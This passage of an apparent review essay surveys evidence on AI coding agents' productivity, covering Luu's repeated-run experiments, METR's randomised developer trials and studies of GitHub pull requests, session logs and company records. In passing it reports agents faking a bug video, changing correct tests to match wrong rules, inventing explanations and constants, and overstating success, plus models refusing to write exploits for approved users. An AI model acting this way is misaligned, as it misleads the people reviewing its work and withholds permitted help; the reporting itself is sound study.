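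Many engineers are somewhere in between. Volkov (2026) argues in *The Z/L Continuum* that how closely people inspect code should depend on the task. Three Dots Labs similarly accepts that a team may not need to read code that mainly controls how a program looks, as long as the team understands the critical parts and keeps them separate from that code.

In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende makes a stronger case for review. He reviews changes to a project more than 15 years old with over a million lines of code. He argues that existing code has been proven in use, while new code still needs somebody to check it, however easily an agent wrote it. Review also gets disproportionately harder as changes grow, because the reviewer has to understand more than the lines that changed.

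Willison's position has moved closer to Luu's. In May, he wrote in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that the two were starting to merge in his own work, which disturbed him. By August he was arguing that reviewing every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. In September he quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wants a higher standard for production code written by Claude, including automated reviews and daily fuzzing.

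Centaur is weaker evidence for unreviewed agent code than it first seems, because the designer who wrote an unreviewed change there understood it and could explain it later. If an agent writes a change and nobody reads it, there may be nobody who can explain it. Passing tests is also little evidence that code will be easy to change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Those agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to feedback, so newer agents that can may do better.

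Luu's September trial further weakens the case for skipping review, because agents rarely built the kind of tests that would make it safe. An expert who has built such a test system and keeps watching it could reasonably stop reading every change. A team that relies on an agent's default behaviour for both its code and its tests would be taking a much bigger risk.

### Filtering false bug reports

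Agents can report bugs much faster than people can check them. Snell spent a frustrating day sorting through security reports that Anthropic had produced with its Mythos model and sent to his employer. Some were real, but many were not. Luu, using a somewhat weaker model at the time, produced a steady supply of bug reports, none known to be false. This suggests that a good checking process matters at least as much as the model.

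Luu has several independent agents try to confirm each bug. If each agent confirms a false report one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, three agents will all confirm it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). In practice their mistakes can overlap. When Luu asked agents in the September trial to compare different implementations of the same thing, some put the same bug in both.

Luu therefore gives the agents different roles. Some imitate well-known engineers, and others are "contrarians" that look for reasons to disagree. The agent playing Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tended to object to unnecessary complexity, while one playing Luu asked for measurements. In Luu's experiments, varying the roles removed more false reports for the same money than asking the same question repeatedly.

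Each report that goes to a person also needs evidence they can inspect, such as a video. Requiring a video reduces false reports somewhat, and having agents review it helps more. Luu gets the best results when the agents examine different things, with one watching the video and another reading the code that produced it. Reading the code could have exposed the fake in 2025, whose video looked convincing.

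The obvious way to check a security bug is to write a working attack, but the newest models often refuse to write one, even for approved users. Luu gives no error rates for any of these methods, so it is hard to know how much each one helps.

### The caveman trial

"Caveman mode" is a set of instructions that makes an agent write in short, clipped phrases. Its creator called it a joke, but its documentation promised savings of up to 75% in tokens, and several of Luu's colleagues recommended it. Luu had GPT-5.5 try to speed up a piece of code 50 times with caveman mode and 50 times without it. A speedup of 1.03 means that the code became 3% faster, and anything below 1 means that it became slower. The averages changed considerably as the runs accumulated:

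| Runs of each | Speedup with caveman mode | Speedup without | Cost per run with caveman mode | Cost per run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 | 0.987 | $12.10 | $23.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $12.45 | $40.38 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.01 | $17.97 | $24.21 |

After two runs, caveman mode seemed to cut the cost by 69%, close to what its supporters claimed. The saving looked that large mostly because the second normal run happened to cost almost $58. After 50 runs the saving was 26%, which was unlikely to be chance. The difference in speedup was less certain. Luu found that a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time if caveman mode made no difference.

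On two other tasks, caveman mode probably made the results slightly worse. Luu also tried it with other models and effort settings, found no consistent pattern, and decided it wasn't worth using.

### How many runs are enough?

The speedups from identical runs of GPT-5.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.075, nearly four times the difference of 0.02 that Luu was trying to measure. If that difference is real, the number of runs needed to detect it reliably is:

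```
runs per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.075² / 0.02² ≈ 221
```

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. At Luu's prices, 221 runs with caveman mode and 221 without would cost about $9,300. With 50 runs of each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 27%.

Most people try a new model or technique only once or twice. If results are roughly normally distributed and caveman mode really is better by 0.02 on average, a single run with it will still do worse than a single run without it 43% of the time. Averaging two runs of each only reduces this to about 39%. A programmer who recommends caveman mode after one good result therefore has almost no evidence that it works.

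The same problem affects comparisons between models. On this task, the best combination of GPT model and settings averaged 1.055 and the worst 0.986. If both vary as much as GPT-5.5 did, the worst will beat the best about a quarter of the time when each is run once. Max Bittker, who runs a start-up that builds training tasks for AI models, told Luu that it is easy to be amazed by a new model and then realise that the old one was still running.

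Detecting larger differences takes far fewer runs. With the same variation, 19 runs of each would be enough to detect a difference of 0.07, and a difference of 0.3 would usually be obvious after one run of each.

### Why the tests ranked models differently

Luu's small tests ranked the models differently because the models have different strengths, so more runs would not have made the tests agree. On the first task, speeding up code, GPT-5.4 did better than the newer GPT-5.5 and cost much less. GPT-5.5 was substantially better at writing a program to play the card game Lost Cities. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than GPT-5.5 at speeding up code but better at writing the Lost Cities program.

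An overall ranking therefore depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose one model is 10 points better at speeding up code and another is 10 points better at writing game programs. If 60% of a benchmark's tasks are about speeding up code and the rest are about writing game programs, the first model wins by 2 points, but it loses by 2 if the percentages are swapped.

Raising the effort setting also had inconsistent effects. GPT-5.6 Luna's results got steadily worse with higher effort on the first task but steadily better on the game task.

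Public benchmarks give conflicting results for similar reasons, and scoring can add more noise. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu had a model regrade the same solutions for one popular benchmark, and 23% of the verdicts changed.

Even a small test that resembles the real job can be misleading. Opus was much better than GPT at the short, single-prompt game task. But when Luu directed the models through the much longer job of building a very strong game program, GPT seemed to do better because Opus kept inventing explanations for what had gone wrong.

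### When agents have to choose the measurements

Longer projects require someone to decide what counts as an improvement, and Luu found agents very bad at this when they worked on a program to play the board game Azul. Every approach GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggested was bad. Later, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 suggested many of the same bad approaches. After 15 to 20 corrections, Fable could work effectively by itself, but the other two could not.

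Luu had no background in machine learning, but with about five hours of his own work he used the earlier models to build a program that could beat the best humans at Azul. After about 20 hours the program was much stronger, and the world champion thought it played better than he did.

Much of Luu's contribution was choosing what to measure. A new version's record against earlier ones was a poor measure of progress, because it could beat them all without getting any better against humans or programs with a different style.

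Luu also looked for the causes of bad moves instead of just preventing them. At one stage, the program almost always opened in the second column. Luu swapped the columns partway through some practice games, rather than making the program choose that column less often, which would have hidden the problem. The program learned when the other columns were valuable, and its play became stronger in general.

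Agents make similar mistakes when analysing data. Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, once concluded that a single task was using 514% of the available resources. Luu still finds such analyses useful as a starting point. In one case, Luu let an agent keep producing bad versions and corrected the errors that stood out. This took about five minutes of Luu's time, spread over a few days. Luu guesses the job would once have taken two days.

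Luu's own trials have some of these weaknesses. Agents set up a comparison of programming languages that Luu published in 2026, and Luu found at least one fault in every minute spent checking their work. Luu fixed several and then stopped looking, so others probably remain.

The tests can also get worse while an agent is working. Luu had agents implement Guards of Atlantis 2, a board game whose printed rules are often ambiguous. When an agent noticed an inconsistency, it sometimes changed a correct test to match a wrong rule. Eventually the agents were changing which rules were wrong without reducing the number of mistakes. Pedro Oliveira had separately built a version by directing a model more closely. Luu compared the two programs, and the comparison revealed about ten bugs in each.

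## Randomised trials with experienced developers

Luu could run the same task 50 times because each run started from scratch and cost about $20. A person can't do a task twice without remembering the first attempt, so it is much harder to measure how much time AI saves an experienced developer.

A randomised trial gets round this by collecting many tasks and randomly choosing which ones the developers may do with AI. With enough tasks, the two groups will be about equally hard, so a large difference in average time is probably due to AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has run two such trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, AI slowed them down. The second had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

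### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

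Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up anything likely to take more than two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

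Because the list of tasks was fixed in advance, developers could not raise their count of completed tasks by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they could in some earlier trials. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three such trials at companies, with 4,867 developers in total. Those who got a tool that suggests code completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. Other trials gave everyone the same exercise. In one, developers with AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues point out that most software work is very unlike this exercise.

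### Slower, but convinced they were faster

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took an estimated 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own advance estimates. Without the adjustment, they took 34% longer on average.

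Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still estimated a cut of 20%. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts imply a time of 76 minutes with AI, and the trial's result implies 119. A developer who spent those 119 minutes and believed that AI had cut the time by 20% would think the task takes about 149 minutes without it.

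The developers weren't bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 both with AI and without it. They could tell a long task from a short one but were wrong about which way AI would change the time. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told IBM that the trial does not fully explain why, according to Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*

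Later research gives more reason to distrust people's impressions. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that positive results were more common where researchers relied on opinions than where they used objective measurements or statistical tests. The studies were also hard to compare because they used a total of 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts.

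METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with it. Most respondents were not in the trial, and this question was about value rather than speed, so both results could be right, but the survey isn't enough to tell whether they are.

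METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help. The projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on, such as which odd line of code was there to support an old version. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the work and doing it by hand. The fifth cause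 was overconfidence, since people who think a tool saves them time will keep using it even when it doesn't.

On a sample of recorded tasks, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting for the AI took only about 4% of their time, and reviewing or cleaning up its work took about 9%. The slowdown also seemed worse on the kinds of task a developer knew best, though the trial was too small to be sure of differences between groups of tasks.

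The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This weakens the common objection that they were slower because they didn't know how to use the tools. Another objection is that hourly pay rewards slow work, but the pay was the same with or without AI, so it could explain the result only if it slowed people down more when they had AI.

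Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, maintains jsdom, which imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. He did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, over about a month of weekends. The agent did not follow the project's style even when neighbouring files contained many examples, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his prompts. It was also surprisingly bad at turning the web's official specifications into code. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made up a constant that was not in the specification, then produced a long justification for including it.

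One of Denicola's tasks with AI, finding out why some tests were slow, took more than four hours instead of the 30 minutes he had expected. He doesn't treat this as proof of anything, because he both overestimated and underestimated how long tasks would take, with and without AI. He noticed that AI made repetitive work more fun. Writing dozens of similar tests became a game of getting the agent to do everything by itself. He doesn't think it was faster, and the enjoyment may be part of why people overestimate the time they save.

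Denicola doubted that more practice would have made much difference, since he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. He expected a larger benefit from giving several agents a task each and reviewing their work in turn, because it would then hardly matter if one got stuck for half an hour. The trial did not test this way of working, which became common soon afterwards.

### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer projects than in the first trial. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

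| | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The estimate for the original developers went from a slowdown to a speedup in the follow-up, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, reports that it was essentially unchanged.

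Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. More data would narrow the intervals but would not resolve METR's main concern that the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI would help most.

Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. One developer who joined compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

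Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had kept back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some also failed to finish tasks they had submitted that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of these.

The recorded times had also become less reliable. If a developer spends ten minutes writing a prompt and checking the result, and does other work for the 40 minutes while the agent runs, the task might be recorded as taking ten minutes or 50. A developer running several agents at once may not know which is closer. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, which a comparison of times does not measure.

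### How missing tasks hide a speedup

One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no time saved, even though AI would cut the total for all ten from 56 hours to 20.

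| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 56 | 20 | 64% |
| All but one of the long tasks | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| Only the eight short tasks | 16 | 16 | 0% |

AI cuts this developer's working time by almost two-thirds, but a trial that includes only the eight short tasks will find no effect. A trial with a thousand such developers would also find no effect if they all withheld the same kind of task.

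METR's method would give a smaller figure even with all ten tasks. It measures proportional changes on a logarithmic scale, so a task that takes 20 hours counts no more than one that takes two. Two tasks in ten take a tenth of the time and the rest don't change, so the average change (the geometric mean) is 0.1 to the power of 2/10, or 0.63, a saving of about 37%. Both figures are correct, but the 64% is the saving in the developer's total working time, while the 37% is the average proportional saving per task.

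The example assumes that the developer is right about the 20 hours, but the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The tasks they kept back may have had less to gain than they thought. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the follow-up's data to test such predictions. Tasks took 12% less time with AI where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% less for the other tasks. The predictions therefore seem somewhat informative, though TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference.

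TFD estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample. The estimate rose to about 20% under the assumption that half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the ones that gained most from AI. TFD calls this a rough illustration, because nobody has data on the missing tasks. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

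The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Ruby admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Ruby also left out large, open-ended projects because they were awkward to describe in advance. The first trial's 19% therefore applies to fairly short, well-defined tasks in code that the developers knew well, which are very different from projects such as Bun's port or syntaqlite.

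### Four robot programmers

In October 2026, a small study of industrial robotics, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), again found that developers did worse with an agent. Fares and Herbold worked with AKE Technologies, a company that builds automated production lines. Its engineers write programs in RAPID, a language for one manufacturer's robots, and check the robot's movements in a simulator. The four participants had used the simulator for 7 to 14 years.

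On each of two days, the engineers worked on six tasks based on real projects, three with an agent and three without AI. Each task had a time limit of 30 to 60 minutes. On the second day they swapped which types of task they did with an agent, so everyone who attended both days did each type both ways. One engineer missed the second day.

| Tasks finished in time | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
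| First day | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Second day | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Both days | 4 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The head of the team also rated how well the programs worked, and on both days those written without AI scored higher on average. He knew which programs the agent had helped write, so his opinion of AI could have affected the ratings.

The engineers used the agent for everything, even adding or removing a comma. Its first answer was often a good start, but it then rewrote large parts of the program for each small correction. The conversations grew very long, and the agent began to undo things that had been right. It could read the code but could not see the simulated robot, which seriously hindered it on tasks such as stacking batteries.

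For the second day, eight weeks later, Fares and Herbold gave the agent the RAPID manual and the project's rules. Its programs then broke far fewer of the company's coding standards, but the engineers still asked it to make every tiny change. The agent did best at the simple but very repetitive task of writing movements between every pair of positions in a set. On the second day, the most frequent AI user among the engineers finished this task with the agent in 15 minutes, and nobody finished any other task with it that day. Even so, the three engineers who came to both days were slightly keener to use AI after the second day than after the first.

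These results provide little evidence about the best agents available in October 2026. The company could not send its customers' code to an outside service, so the agent ran on a single local graphics processor. It used Claude Code as its harness, but its model was GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to run and which is much weaker than the best models. Fares and Herbold don't regard their study as a controlled experiment, since it had only four developers and they changed the agent halfway through. Still, many companies with confidential code face the same restrictions, and a result with a local model may be more relevant to them than one with the best model.

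### What trials can show about newer models

The first trial ended about five months before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Soon after METR published the result, Ruby warned that citing it as current three months later would be a mistake. The 19% slowdown is now useful mainly as a warning about self-reports. Some of the causes of the slowdown may have faded faster than others. Newer models are much more reliable but, as Wu found, they may still not know a project's unwritten rules.

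Even a trial with the latest models and no missing tasks would measure something narrower than most people want to know, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do as well as how long each one takes. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests, which take an hour each. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer writes eight a day instead of four.

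The old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, now takes six hours instead of eight, so the engineer does it 33% faster. The new day's work, four documents and eight pull requests, takes eight hours instead of the 12 it would have taken without AI, so the engineer does it 50% faster. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of the work is between these two figures, depending on how much the engineer needed the extra pull requests.

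The gap widens when one kind of work starts to take much less time. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives 67% for the old work and 200% for the new. In the extreme case, people spend their time on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have bothered with before. These can make the measured saving enormous even if the results have little value. A trial's result therefore depends on whether developers list the tasks they would do anyway or the ones they would choose with an agent available.

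Comparing how long tasks take also leaves out what developers learn about their own code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so those students had to write most of the program themselves.

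The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about what was in their code and how it worked. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the other group, and worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting programs. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit tended to understand the least. The model was GPT-4.1, already old by then, and students building a small game are very different from METR's developers. But Maganti, a professional with years of experience, also lost track of code that an agent had written.

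Trials of larger projects would be extremely expensive because somebody has to do the work without AI. Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would take three engineers a year. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour and about 2,000 working hours a year, a single task in the comparison group would cost $900,000. The models would also be out of date by the time the engineers finished.

Researchers have therefore turned to other evidence. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce to estimate that agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output there. The estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. METR also measures time horizons, the length of task a model can complete by itself. This measurement doesn't require developers to give up AI tools for half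 their work.

METR is considering new trial designs, but each has a drawback. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which nobody could withhold, but these would be more like the artificial exercises that Becker and colleagues had set out to avoid.

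## Pull requests, session logs and company records

Developers who refuse to give up AI for a trial still leave records of their work. GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, keeps failed public pull requests as well as successful ones, and some developers and companies have let researchers study their private logs. These records cover far more ordinary work than the accounts of Bun or syntaqlite, so they help show whether those projects were typical. But the developers chose their own tools and tasks, so it is easy to mistake a difference between people for an effect of AI.

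### Which pull requests maintainers accepted

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five agents wrote for fairly popular GitHub projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) draws on the same collection and covers December 2024 to July 2025, so these agents all predate Claude Opus 4.5.

Maintainers merged 71% of the pull requests. They merged 84% of changes to documentation, 79% of changes to a project's automatic checks and 74% of changes to its build process, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make code faster.

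The main confounder is that Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51% of those from the other four agents combined. Codex may have been better, but the agents also open pull requests at different stages of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how GitHub's Copilot agent works in a draft pull request, so its failed attempts stay on the record. A developer using Codex can look at the result before opening a pull request.

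| Agent | Pull requests | All merged | New features merged | Bug fixes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 54% | 43% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 57% | 57% |

For every agent except Devin, bug fixes succeeded at least as often as new features. Bug fixes have a lower overall success rate largely because Codex wrote only 54% of them, compared with 69% of the features. The low rate for performance changes is more convincing, because they were the least successful kind of change for all four agents that attempted more than three of them.

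Ehsani and colleagues also read 600 unmerged pull requests from the five agents to find out why they were not merged. Nobody had engaged with 38% of them before they closed. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed the project's automatic tests or builds. Reviewers rejected only about 6% because the code was incorrect or incomplete. Many of these pull requests never got a proper review, so failure to merge is often poor evidence about the quality of the code.

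Comparing agents with people has similar problems, because a maintainer may trust a regular contributor more than a stranger. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a fairer comparison, between pull requests from the same authors and projects. Maintainers merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than the human ones.

### How much agent code users kept

Baumann and colleagues collected more recent sessions. They first released the data in April 2026, and the current version covers eight months starting in February. It includes eight widely used agents, though Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the data. The main limitation is that the developers all chose to publish their logs, so they may be unusually keen on agents or unusually careful in using them.

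Users committed 59% of the code their agents wrote. They dropped about 30% of it, and the agents rewrote most of the rest, usually after a user objected. Uncommitted code could still be useful. Wu's discarded prototypes for SkyWalking, for example, helped him choose a better design.

Users of Claude Code corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it after another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification only about 3% of the time. So the constant correction that Maganti and Wu describe seems normal, even in much smaller projects.

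Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success scores. Most often, the user had stopped the agent before it produced anything useful, or the agent had done something unrelated to the request. They also cite the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions. Luu's fake video was probably an unusual case, although people analysing logs can miss a convincing deception.

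The data on security are more worrying. A scanning tool found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents both contributed and 0.12 where people wrote everything. The share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% in February to more than half in recent months.

*Not All Agents Are Equal*, which uses older data, reports the opposite. The odds of a security weakness were 37% lower in agents' pull requests than in human ones, mainly because agents less often left passwords in the code or used certain risky commands. Both results could be right, since the studies cover different projects and models and count weaknesses differently. People may also let agents write all the code in the kinds of program where such weaknesses are common.

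### What successful agents did differently

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 combinations of harness and model on the same 500 bugs from Python projects. The models ranged from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and hidden tests checked whether each fix worked. The study produced 9,374 step-by-step records of the agents' actions.

For every combination, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. Difficult bugs both take longer and cause more failures, so a long run is not necessarily a bad sign. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same bug, successful runs were slightly longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failures.

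Success was more closely related to how agents spent those steps. The combinations that read more code before their first edit solved more bugs (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on checks (0.50). Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of the bugs, while Opus 4.5 read for about nine steps first and solved almost 80%.

These correlations don't prove that reading first causes success. Each combination behaved much the same on easy and hard bugs, so the evidence comes from comparing 19 combinations. The better models may both read more and reason better. One combination solved 78% of the bugs with hardly any checks.

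The model mattered more than the harness. Switching harnesses changed a Claude model's success rate by 19.4 percentage points in an early generation, 3.8 in the next and 0.9 in the latest. LangChain made a large gain by changing only its harness, but on a different set of tasks. The harness probably matters more in projects like Carlini's compiler, where it has to keep many agents working for days.

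No combination solved 12 of the bugs that had short, simple fixes. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they misjudged where or how to fix the problem. One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. On some screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution for display. It saved the doubled value with the chart, so the resolution doubled each time someone saved and reopened the chart, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent edited four files to prevent the doubling, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the chart. Wu and the New York University researcher had also seen agents patch symptoms in their own projects.

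### A company that doubled its pull requests

Unlike the studies above, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a whole company adopts agents. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. The developers used Cursor and later mostly Claude Code, with no limit on spending. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

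Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase probably didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of it.

The main confounder is that developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, since developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and by more in later months.

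AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was only about 12%, and the true effect may have been zero. This fits the slowdown METR found among experienced developers working on mature projects.

We can't tell from these records how much the new models of late 2025 contributed. Output rose after Opus 4.5 came out, but He and colleagues found an equally large jump when they used August 2025 as a fake release date. Demirer and colleagues give better evidence that the models mattered. They followed people who had adopted Claude Code as soon as it was available, and found that Claude Code's effect on their output rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out.

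Human review did not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

For every 100 pull requests the company had per month in early 2025, it had 310 in April 2026, partly because more people were writing code. At the shares above, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment from a reviewer also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful review in total, though it covered a smaller share of pull requests.

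Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. If quality had collapsed, reverts would probably have shown it.

### Why releases rose by only 30%

The study by He and colleagues had no records of what the company released to its customers. Demirer and colleagues followed public work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and March 2026. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, and agents including Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The table combines their estimates for all these tools.

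| What developers produced | Amount relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The main confounder is that people often try a new tool just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They also applied their method to Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if Docker caused none of that rise, it is much smaller than the effect they found for AI agents.

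The 180% rise in commits is the sum of three estimates from different sets of people: 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents that work alongside a developer and 34% for agents that work independently. Each estimate is an average of individual percentage increases, which were largest among the least active developers. Weighting the results by how much each group normally produced reduces the 109% to roughly 70%.

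Releases can rise much less than commits because writing code is only part of the work. If writing takes a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, then:

```
releases, relative to before = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)
```

Suppose a release used to take 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times faster, those 36 hours become about 13. The release now takes 77 hours, so the same people can produce 30% more releases. Even if the code took no time, each release would still take 64 hours, and the gain would be only 56%. But if the code took 13 hours and the team halved the other 64, it could more than double its releases.

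The 36 hours is an assumption that happens to reproduce the 30%, and nobody measured the real division of time. Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that human work, so most of the gain disappears before release. They expect more of the gain to reach release as agents take over later stages.

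More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Many of these apps may be what METR calls "Cadillac tasks". They could also be good but hard to find, and the data leave out software that people write for themselves or their employers.

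### Whether a merged change is a good one

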